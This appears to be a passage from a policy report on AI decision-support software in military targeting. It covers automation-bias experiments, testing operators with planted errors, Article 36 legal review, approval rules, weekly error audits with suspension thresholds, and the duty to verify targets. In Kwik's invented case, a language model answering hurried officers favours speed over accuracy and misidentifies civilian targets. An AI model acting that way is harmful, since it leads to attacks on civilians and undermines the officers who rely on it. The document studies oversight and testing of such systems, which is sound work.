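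Realistic tests take a lot of operator time. If operators catch 54 of 60 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 80% to 96%. If 5% of recommendations contain errors, a test with 60 errors needs 1,200 recommendations, which take 20 hours to review at a minute each. The 60 errors should also be spread over many operators, since one person's mistakes tend to be similar.

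### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features hidden. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others, after giving an initial answer, they received advice that was correct or incorrect at random, from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

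Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those in the middle of the range and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these rates include changes from a wrong answer to the right one, so on their own they measure how much people relied on the advice, not whether that was too much.

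Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials in which it was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that the wrong advice misled cadets 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

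The cadets and the public had almost the same average score on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), so an army that relied on the questionnaire would have missed the twofold difference in their behaviour. Trust scores also didn't predict who would follow wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better result, but say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and the comparison group took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit, identified aircraft from a guide and faced no enemy. People may get into the habit of accepting advice from a system that is usually right, but the experiment could not reproduce this because about half the advice was wrong. It also measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked threats because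 the system had raised no alert.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that this error was much more common than accepting wrong advice. The counts make that conclusion doubtful. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, roughly 258, must have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections. But the cadets had correctly identified 77% of the aircraft during practice without help, so in most of those 229 trials they had probably already chosen the right answer and kept it because the advice agreed. The figure is therefore weak evidence that cadets ignore good systems.

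### Reliance errors in both directions

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The organisation, as well as individual operators, relied too heavily on the system. A planted-error test would miss the organisation's over-reliance if it let operators use their own judgement when their unit's procedures would normally require them to follow the machine.

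The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's systems had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. Better software would not have stopped the crew from misreading or ignoring correct data.

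Experiments outside the military also find that people trust AI both too much and too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI. They missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer of their own with a correct one from AI, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from AI 1.7% of the time. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time. Being good at the questions didn't make a team good at using AI, and some strong teams ignored help they needed. An army should therefore not assume that its best analysts will use the software best.

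Ignoring good advice can lead to errors as well as delay. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined people checking court cases against a list of legal requirements. Reviewers working alone performed worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. When they used the assistant, they accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. In targeting, an operator might ignore a correct warning that the building next to the shed is a clinic.

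### What helps operators catch errors

Governments mention training more often than any other remedy. Nearly 60 states have endorsed a political declaration that calls for it, and Nadibaidze and colleagues also recommend it. But training did not fully protect the physicians in the medical test with planted errors. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

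Professional experience seems to reduce overreliance on AI a little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching. When the AI showed a wrong label without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. Some would have been wrong without the AI, but participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these errors. When the AI gave only written reasoning as an explanation, the two groups did not differ significantly.

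Explanations can increase over-reliance, as one form did significantly in the tutoring study. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways to help people check facts when the AI had low confidence in its own verdict. The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, worked better. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

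For the shed, this would mean showing the officer the footage and its date before, or instead of, the label "launcher garage". But the software would still choose the footage. If it picked the three minutes when a long vehicle drove in and left out two hours of flour deliveries, an officer who never saw the label could make the same mistake.

Displayed confidence could direct human attention to doubtful cases, but it helps only if it is well calibrated and people respond to it sensibly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 items for which it had low confidence, and people who saw its answers to such items adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. The same pattern did not appear in the study when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. An army that sends doubtful targets to a human analyst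 might get better decisions by withholding the software's guess.

General statements about reliability can also mislead. In an experiment, West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, although the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as evidence of well-judged trust, and it would have been sensible if the label had been truthful.

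A forced delay gives the operator time to check a recommendation but doesn't ensure that she does. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that made people think about an AI's plan and draft before judging them. Over-reliance was lowest with a prompt about the plan's assumptions and highest with a "what if" prompt, so what people are asked to think about during the delay matters. The effect was small, and the task was writing, not targeting. Delay also adds to the workload. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, a compulsory minute for each would occupy about 17 people without a break.

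An independent second reviewer who also catches 40% of errors would reduce the 30 that got past the hurried operators to 18. If both reviewers look at the same screen and make the same mistakes, all 30 will still get through. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams in virtual reality, warns that a misleading AI can lead several operators to make the same error confidently. The second reviewer should therefore judge the shed, preferably using a different source, before learning what the software or the first reviewer concluded. Testers can check whether this works by counting the planted errors that both reviewers accept.

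### What "a human approved it" shows

An approval record shows who accepted a recommendation and when, but not whether that person examined the evidence, could have detected an error, felt free to refuse, or met the legal duty to check the target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

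Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) believe that the systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up, but this is an impression, not a measurement. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished Minab inquiry also described heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Reports of hurried approval can also be wrong, and Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza probably were.

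An army could settle some of these doubts by logging how long each review took, which images the officer opened, whether she consulted a source outside the system and how often she rejected a recommendation. But even a detailed log may not explain why an officer approved all 340 recommendations in a day. The software may have been right every time, or she may have stopped checking. Testing her with planted errors at the same pace would help show which is more likely. If she caught 90% of the planted errors, and the software was known to err in 5% of cases, she should have rejected about 15 of the 340.

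## Legal review and approval for use

The testers now have results for the launcher software and for the officers who use it. Before a headquarters can rely on the system, a lawyer has to consider whether using it would break international law, and an official has to decide whether to field it. Both steps are well established for new missiles, but states and scholars disagree about whether the lawyer has a duty to examine software that only makes recommendations.

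### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined the protocol to review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. The state must determine whether any rule of international law that binds it would prohibit the item's use in some or all circumstances. It should not field an item that would be prohibited in all circumstances, and it should restrict the use of one that would be prohibited only in some. For decision support, restrictions are more likely than a complete ban, because few rules could make analytical software unlawful in all circumstances.

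In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) describes the review as a purely legal assessment, separate from any judgement about efficiency, ethics or cost. The treaty does not prescribe who carries it out. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or even a commander could do it, though Buchan doubts that a commander in the field would have the technical knowledge to review AI. The reviewer cannot rely on the seller's opinion or on another state's review.

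The reviewer considers the normal or expected use of an item, not possible misuse. For decision support, expected use includes how the staff work with the software. If hurried officers accept most of the software's errors, a reviewer who assumes a careful officer with plenty of time will not be assessing the system's expected use.

Compliance with Article 36 is poor. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but review new weapons. The United States does so as policy and denies that customary law requires it. Buchan argues that a narrower duty still binds both countries, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every party to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. That duty would require them to check weapons against humanitarian law before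 fielding them, whereas Article 36 requires reviews from the first study onwards and against all international law.

### The dispute over "means or method of warfare"

One argument for excluding decision support from legal review is that it does not itself cause harm. A weapon is commonly understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence. The launcher software only puts a label on a screen, and an officer bound by the law of targeting decides how to respond. Older commentary often treated "means" as another word for weapons, and on that reading the software is not a means either. A second, practical argument is that almost everything at a headquarters informs attacks, including weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and reviewing all of it would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work.

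The argument for reviewing decision-support systems starts from their influence on attacks. The treaty lists means and methods of warfare alongside weapons, so those terms should cover more than weapons. Buchan uses a definition common in recent writing, under which a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A system that processes information for targeting meets this definition. Buchan therefore counts three Israeli systems as means of warfare, even though people make the final decision. They are Lavender, Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Buchan's view seems right, since a missile needs review even though a person decides to fire it.

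Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate, but a map layer is part of the targeting process if staff use it to check for clinics near a target. A clinic missing from the map could lead to as many deaths as a wrong label on the shed. The same product could therefore need a review at one headquarters and not at another, depending on how staff use it.

A third approach asks what the software does and how much depends on it. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, derives four criteria from the way states have understood the treaty's terms. An item needs a review if it meets all of them:

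- it poses a challenge to the application of humanitarian law;
- it is integral to military decision-making;
- it has a significant impact on military operations;
- it contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

The launcher software would probably meet all four criteria once staff build their target lists from its output. A program that schedules lorry repairs would fail at least the last. Under these criteria, a state would not have to review every spreadsheet, but it could interpret "significant" and "critical" to exclude software it would rather not examine. Applying the first criterion also requires a lawyer to examine the software before she knows whether the law requires her to.

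A lawyer could spend an hour on each new tool, write down whether it affects who or what the force attacks, and order a full review if it does. The army would then not need to settle what the drafters meant in 1977. An unnecessary review takes some weeks of a lawyer's time, but skipping a necessary one may leave a foreseeable danger to civilians unnoticed until after a strike.

### How states apply the rule

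American practice comes closest to excluding decision support from legal review. The Pentagon's policy requires a legal review of weapons and weapon systems, but not of means and methods of warfare more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limits a weapon system's components to those that directly injure people or damage property. A stand-alone recommender such as the launcher software would fall outside that definition.

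Whether software gets a legal review can depend on where it is installed. The Netherlands and Switzerland have explained that the review of a missile should cover a targeting sensor bought as part of the missile system. On this view, the launcher software would get a review if it were part of a missile's guidance, but might not if it ran on a headquarters server. Germany's understanding of "methods" could close part of this gap because, according to Klonowska, it includes plans, concepts and doctrines for operations. A doctrine of working down a machine-ranked target list might then need a review even if the software did not.

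Australia leaves it to its defence lawyers to decide whether decision support tools need an Article 36 review. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) covers all military AI, including tools that help commanders make sense of data. But its passage on Article 36 concerns "AI in a weapon system" and does not mention decision support. The passage requires personnel to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether, and at what stages, a review is necessary. An earlier department rule uses the treaty's wider wording, "weapons, means and methods". It requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision gate for anything new or materially modified in these categories, and requires a review before it enters service. If the lawyers regard targeting software as a means of warfare,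 this rule already covers it.

Allies' systems create a further gap. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a hypothetical officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's model. The officer does not know whether to apply the partner's standard or Australia's. If Australia had bought the model, it would have had to conduct its own review. But it is debatable whether Australia has acquired or adopted anything when it receives only the model's recommendations.

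### What the reviewer needs from testers

Buchan identifies four difficulties in reviewing AI. Developers often can't explain why a system behaves as it does, so good test results may reflect luck. The training data may be incomplete or biased. Systems that go on learning may change after the test. An enemy may tamper with a system or disguise civilian objects as military ones. Being able to explain the system's behavior matters a great deal when the reviewer has to judge untested conditions, but it matters less than Buchan suggests for conditions that testers have sampled well, because good results from a large random sample are unlikely to be luck.

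The table applies these points to the launcher software. The last column gives a condition the reviewer could impose if the testers have nothing to offer.

| Evidence from testers | What it tells the reviewer | Possible condition if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version, its function and its intended users | Which use she is reviewing | None; she returns the file |
| Error rates for each condition, with the number of independent trials | Where the software can tell military from civilian buildings | Use only in conditions that testers have covered |
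| The sources of the training data and the gaps in it | Which places or people the software has hardly seen | No use in those places |
| Results with real operators at a wartime pace | How many errors staff will catch | A cap on recommendations per hour |
| Trials with decoys, false data and cyber intrusion | Whether an enemy could direct strikes at civilians | A second source that does not pass through the system |
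| A list of everything that can change in service | When the approval stops describing the system | A frozen version with no automatic updates |

According to Buchan, technical experts must show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to confine it to defensive purposes, limit it to stable environments or require direct human control at all times. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that nobody can use the system lawfully, in which case the state must not deploy it.

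Requiring human control adds little to decision support, because a person already makes the decision. A useful condition would specify what that person has to do. Buchan comes close to this in discussing the system Where's Daddy?. Because it leads to attacks on people at home, Buchan thinks reviewers must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. Reviewers should also urge commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition.

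The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), as Buchan quotes it, recommends building such conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Otherwise the officers who use the system may never see them. Outsiders can rarely check whether states do this, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

### Kwik's case for repeated review

Most rules on repeating a legal review require it when the system changes. Buchan agrees and would require a new review after a "material change". Software that guards a state's own networks would need one if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. A change in the state's legal obligations would also require a new review. Buchan rejects the continuous review throughout a system's life that some states and scholars support.

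*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) uses an invented case to show what this approach can miss. A language model that performed reliably in tests advises officers on targets. In service, officers under pressure write their questions in a hurried style, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy and misidentifies targets. A month later, a non-governmental organisation reveals that many of the approved targets were civilian.

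In this hypothetical case, the army learned something new about the system, which Kwik calls an "epistemic transformation". The model had always been capable of this behaviour, and nobody had changed it or moved it to a new theatre. A rule that requires another review only after modifications would not have applied, even though a reasonable reviewer would revoke the approval. Kwik proposes treating every review as provisional. The state would collect data from deployments without waiting for complaints, keep the legal assessment open after fielding, and apply new restrictions immediately.

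Kwik presents this as a recommendation, not as existing law, because Article 36 mentions study, development, acquisition and adoption but no later stage. Some national rules already require part of what Kwik recommends. A 2018 Belgian rule that Kwik cites requires a new evaluation when relevant new information becomes available after a review. Read literally, it would cover the case of the hurried officers, because it applies when there is new information, even if the system has not changed.

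Kwik judges the testers in the invented case somewhat too leniently, treating the failure as an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen while conceding that a high-stress simulation might have revealed it. Language models are now well known to be sensitive to wording, so testers should try hurried questions before the model enters service. But the general point still holds, because some other fault will always escape the tests.

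Repeated review also needs data that armies are bad at collecting. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan showing that American assessments after strikes were often slow and incomplete and rarely considered harm to civilians. Even with good data, a formal review may take longer than the month in which the damage occurred. Kwik therefore adds a faster procedure at the operational level, in which units report errors to one another as well as to their superiors. Five platoons sharing reports would see a pattern in misidentifications that each platoon alone might dismiss as a one-off.

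When commanders see a pattern but don't know its cause, Kwik wants them to act on the broadest plausible explanation. Suppose several headquarters report that the launcher software has flagged food stores in one town, and an officer suspects that the solar panels on the roofs are the cause. She should stop using the software throughout the town until someone has tested that explanation, because banning only recommendations for buildings with panels would mean relying on a guess.

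### Who approves the system, and under which rules

Software needs approval beyond a legal review before it enters service. In the United States, a programme manager and a lead engineer assemble the plans and evidence, with help from specialists in testing, cybersecurity and contracts. A decision authority then approves the programme at each gate and accepts the remaining risk. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the documents that guide these people. The Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, requires a test strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and a support plan before development begins, followed by frequent releases.

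The programme also needs an authority to operate. The official who grants it accepts the security risk of running the software on military networks, but does not certify that the software works. Secure software can still misidentify buildings, for example by labelling food stores as launcher garages.

The table lists the main rules and their dates. The dates for the American acquisition and test instructions and the AI office's guidance come from Lugo and Davis's November 2025 list.

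| Rule | Version | Application to decision support | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.87, on the Software Acquisition Pathway | October 2020 | Applies to custom software bought through this route | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Instruction 5000.89, on test and evaluation | November 2020 | Applies to acquisition programmes, without being specific to AI | Binding within the Pentagon |
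| Manual 5000.101, on operational tests of AI | 2024 | Applies to AI-enabled systems in operational testing | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Test guidance from the Pentagon's AI office | 2024 | Covers AI testing in detail | Supplementary guidance |
| Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | 25 January 2023 | Does not reach stand-alone decision support | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 | Version 1.1, 13 November 2024 | Applies to AI across defence | Part 1 is mandatory within the Ministry of Defence |

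These are internal rules, so the ministry that issued them can amend them without a vote in the legislature.

Directive 3000.09 sets the strictest approval procedure of the American rules. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive governs weapon systems, so software that only advises a headquarters doesn't need their approval. The directive would apply if engineers connected the launcher software to a drone that attacked whatever the software flagged.

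Britain's publication avoids this dividing line by covering military AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. It calls for "appropriate human oversight" and requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for their use of AI. Australia's policy likewise requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI capability at every stage of its life. That officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, and pass them on in writing to any successor. An inquiry can therefore start with a named officer, but the policy sets no error rate above which the officer must refuse to accept the risks.

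The American instructions share this weakness. Lugo and Davis worked through the planning phase on paper for an imaginary targeting system that combined imagery, radar and intercepted signals, and for an ordinary flight-planning program as a comparison. The rules consistently supported cybersecurity and building software in modules, but gave little or no direction on the quality of training data, tracing a result back to a particular model, when to retrain, or how to handle declining performance. The AI office's guidance fills some of these gaps, but programme offices have to find it and decide for themselves how to apply it. Lugo and Davis judged the documents and not real programmes, so a good office may do much better than the rules require.

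Lugo and Davis point out that the Pentagon increasingly buys generative AI through licences and large platform contracts, including Palantir's. Unless the contract prevents it, a vendor may update its platform more often than anyone retests it.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major American systems, reports to the defense secretary and Congress, and is independent of the services that want the systems. In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth reduced the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He called the functions he cut redundant and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

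The memorandum reduced the number of people outside the services who can examine a test plan in advance and question the results afterwards. It left in place the test instructions and the 1983 law that established the office, and the services' own test agencies still run the trials. If the office kept the same number of programmes, each person would have about twice as many, without contractors to help. Losing reviewers is a particular problem for AI because the office had issued its manual on testing such systems only the year before, and few people have experience of applying it.

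The cuts make it more likely that a test result will be checked only by people who work for the organisation that wants the system, as with the Air Force's evaluation of its own planning experiments. The cuts do not make any result wrong, but an official who signs an approval should ask who scored the trials and whether those people could have failed the system without harming their own programme.

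### Conditions, expiry and retesting

An approval can be limited to what the evidence supports. For the launcher software, it might allow version 4.2 to nominate buildings in the tested towns, at night, from infrared footage taken below 4,000 metres. It might limit the system to 20 recommendations per officer per hour and require confirmation from a source outside the system before any building goes on the strike list. It would also name the officer who monitors the system and expire after six months.

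The expiry date guards against changes in conditions that nobody notices. Without one, an approval tends to last until an accident, because the staff who depend on the software have little reason to question it. The right period depends mainly on how fast the enemy adapts. Six months might be suitable on a quiet border but far too long in Ukraine.

Some events should end the approval before it expires. Directive 3000.09 has a good list of them, although it binds only autonomous weapons programmes. According to the passage Kwik quotes, an earlier approval no longer covers a variant whose algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The table applies the same idea to the launcher software.

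| Event | Why the old results may not hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may err on different buildings, even if its average score is the same | Both versions on the same new images, and the accuracy of the stated confidence |
| New data source | Old or false entries may affect the ranking | Complete runs with the source connected, disconnected and deliberately corrupted |
| New theatre | Buildings look different, and fewer of them may be military | A new sample from the area, and the share of flags that are right |
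| Changed enemy behaviour | The trials did not include the new disguise | Recent examples, or staged ones if there are too few |

A cut in the review team belongs on the list as well, because more errors will then get past the staff.

The directive's word "substantially" is hard to apply because even light retraining can change a model's answers in unexpected places. Testers can get a quick indication by running the old and new versions on, say, 1,000 recent images. If the versions give the same label to 990 of them, their error rates on those images differ by at most one percentage point. Testers can establish this without knowing what the buildings contain. A one-point rise may still be too much if the approval was based on a 2% error rate. In that case, testers have to investigate the ten disagreements and draw a larger sample.

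The American dispute with Anthropic shows that a new model can be introduced for reasons unrelated to testing. The Cove's article uses the dispute to argue that Australia should publish a rule on when a new, retrained or updated model requires another Article 36 review. The article treats current Australian policy as a commitment to review at acquisition. The policy's wording is somewhat broader and refers to reviews "as required throughout the technology life cycle", but it does not specify any event that would require one.

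### A weekly audit with a stopping rule

Some changes happen without warning. For example, the enemy may start parking lorries in front of empty sheds, or a supplier of map data may stop updating its files. The army has to check the software's recommendations while the software is in use to catch these changes.

Suppose the approval assumes that 2% of recommendations are wrong. Each week, auditors draw 200 recommendations at random, including ones that the staff rejected, and find out what each building really was. At that rate, they should find about four errors. The rule is to suspend the software if they find nine or more.

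The army can calculate how well this works using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors in a fixed number of independent checks. If the true rate is still 2%, nine or more errors will turn up in about 2% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate has risen to 6%, the audit will detect the increase in about 85% of weeks. The next table shows the results for other thresholds.

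| Suspend at | False alarm (true rate 2%) | Catches a rise to 4% | Catches a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 4.9% of weeks | 55% | 92% |
| 9 errors | 2.0% of weeks | 41% | 85% |
| 10 errors | 0.7% of weeks | 28% | 77% |

The rule is much slower to detect a doubling to 4%. It misses such a rise in more than half of all weeks, though the chance of at least one alarm within four weeks is about 88%. If the software makes 2,400 recommendations a week, a rise from 2% to 6% adds about 96 wrong ones every week until the alarm, and some of those will get past the staff.

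The audit also depends on establishing the ground truth in each case. If auditors cannot resolve 40 of the 200 cases and drop them, the chance of catching a rise to 6% in a given week falls from 85% to about 63% if the unresolved cases are no worse than the others, and further if they are worse. The army should be cautious about replacing unresolved cases and should report how many there are, because a sudden increase may mean that the enemy has become better at hiding.

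An average can also hide a local failure here. If a tenth of the recommendations concern towns at night, and the error rate for those jumps from 2% to 20% while staying at 2% elsewhere, the overall rate rises only to 3.8%. The audit then triggers an alert in about a third of weeks. If errors in towns at night are especially dangerous, those recommendations need their own sample and alert threshold.

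The binomial calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a single bad map entry can produce nine errors at once. The army should still suspend the software under the rule, because when the alarm is raised nobody knows whether the nine errors have one cause or nine. If investigators trace them all to a map entry, the army can correct it, search for similar ones and resume use fairly quickly. It should not simply draw another 200 cases and resume use if they pass, because software with a 6% error rate would pass that second audit about 15% of the time.

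Finally, the approval should settle who can suspend the software and how the staff will work without it. The decision to suspend it should not rest with the officer whose target list depends on it. A headquarters that has replaced a large targeting staff with 20 people and Maven may be unable to return to manual work during a battle, and its commander will then be tempted to dismiss every alarm as false. To enforce the threshold of nine errors, the army has to keep enough trained people to do the work more slowly, or accept in advance that it will strike fewer targets until the software is back in use.

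## Verifying an AI-recommended target before an attack

An approval allows a headquarters to use a program under stated conditions, but it doesn't settle whether the staff may attack a particular building. Suppose an approved program flags a warehouse as an arms store. Before attacking, planners and decision-makers must "do everything feasible to verify" that the warehouse is a lawful target, under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. This duty concerns the warehouse itself, so the program's good record on other buildings cannot fulfil it.

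### Article 57 phrase by phrase

"Those who plan or decide upon an attack" covers more people than senior commanders. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought the duty could realistically apply only to those commanders. Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that state practice has since moved away from that view. He cites the British military manual, which extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief and their planners down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The duty applies to anyone who has any discretion over how the attack proceeds. For the warehouse, that includes the officer who proposes it as a target and the commander who approves it.

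The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target is a standard of effort. One draft by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, but Britain opposed this as an unrealistic absolute duty. Under the "everything feasible" standard, an attacker who bombs a real arms store on a guess breaches the duty even if no civilian dies, but one who hits a food store after doing everything feasible to verify it does not.

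Many states define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A post on the ICRC law and policy blog describes the whole treaty article as a negotiated balance between the two. Commanders may consider other urgent demands for drones and the danger to troops who would have to gather more information. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats a check as feasible, and therefore required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. He distinguishes this from the proportionality test. Two more hours of drone footage would be feasible if the drone were idle and the arms were unlikely to move, but might not be if the drone were guiding troops out of an ambush.

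The phrase "the objectives to be attacked" refers to specific people or objects. As Sari points out, deciding that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the vehicle in a sensor's view is a launcher or a lorry. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber likewise looked at who the victims were in each incident and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

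The attacker has to confirm that the target is not civilian, has no special protection, and is a military objective, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits attacking it. Sari finds this order illogical, because the law defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. He reduces the list to whether the target is a military objective and, if so, whether any other provision prohibits attacking it. A warehouse used as a medical depot, for example, has special protection.

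### How much doubt the law tolerates

Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. If attackers doubt whether something normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is in military use, they must presume that it is not. This presumption would cover a food wholesaler's warehouse but not a depot built for the army. The officer should therefore find out early what the warehouse was normally used for.

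Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, and states disagree. According to Sari, Britain applies it only when the doubt is "substantial", and Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Under an ICRC commentary, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, a standard many specialists reject as unrealistic. An officer who is 60% sure about the warehouse would pass the Norwegian test and probably fail the French one. Sari considers any fixed threshold a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of an error. An officer who is sure enough to pass her country's test must still make any remaining feasible checks, because she has a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

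The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status. A commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, recounts that the Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual asserted that customary law contains no such presumption. Another commentary from the institute quotes the manual's reasoning that a presumption could encourage defenders to stop separating military objectives from civilians, and that fighters might exploit it, which would increase the danger to civilians.

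The 2023 revision of the American manual reversed its starting point by requiring decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A third Lieber Institute commentary explains that commanders then make a judgement in good faith, and that some remaining doubt does not bar an attack. The Protocol resolves doubt in favour of civilian status, while the manual lets a commander weigh the doubt with everything else. According to Sari, the manual does exclude attacks based on "mere speculation". Whether a program's label meets this standard is open to argument, because a confidence figure of 88% is information, but an officer who cannot tell what produced it is close to speculating.

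### Wolf's stages as a procedure

Wolf divides the use of AI in targeting into the stages of legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. He argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage, because a mistake at any of them can lead to an attack on civilians. He illustrates the stages with the reported use of the Lavender and Where's Daddy? systems in Gaza, without assuming that the reports are accurate.

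Legal qualification determines which classes of people or objects an army may attack, such as buildings where the enemy stores weapons. Wolf finds few signs that states use AI for this decision, but a program can still influence it through the categories the program uses. If the program's label "military storage" also covers buildings that hold tents and blankets, the label is wider than the class the lawyer approved, and some of the buildings under it may not be lawful targets. An army can check for this by having a lawyer write down why an attack on a member of the class would be lawful, then comparing that explanation with the labelled examples used to train the program.

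Classification determines whether this warehouse belongs to the class, and the AI contributes most at this step. The munitions inside would make the warehouse a military objective, but the program cannot detect them. It relies on what Wolf calls proxy features, such as guards, night deliveries and reinforced doors, which tend to accompany munitions. Each is weak evidence alone, so the program combines many of them. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten of a program's features has a 90% probability of being a fighter, and one who shows only nine has perhaps 80%. A pharmaceutical wholesaler also has guards, night deliveries and reinforced doors, so the program could mistake its warehouse for a munitions store.

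Somebody must also decide how many features a target has to show before the program selects it. Wolf imagines a program that is right 99% of the time when a target shows every feature, although only half of the real targets do. Lowering the requirement to 90% of the features would find more of the enemy but also wrongly select more civilians. An engineer may have set this threshold months earlier, but Wolf treats it as a choice for the commander, who has to weigh missed targets against harm to civilians.

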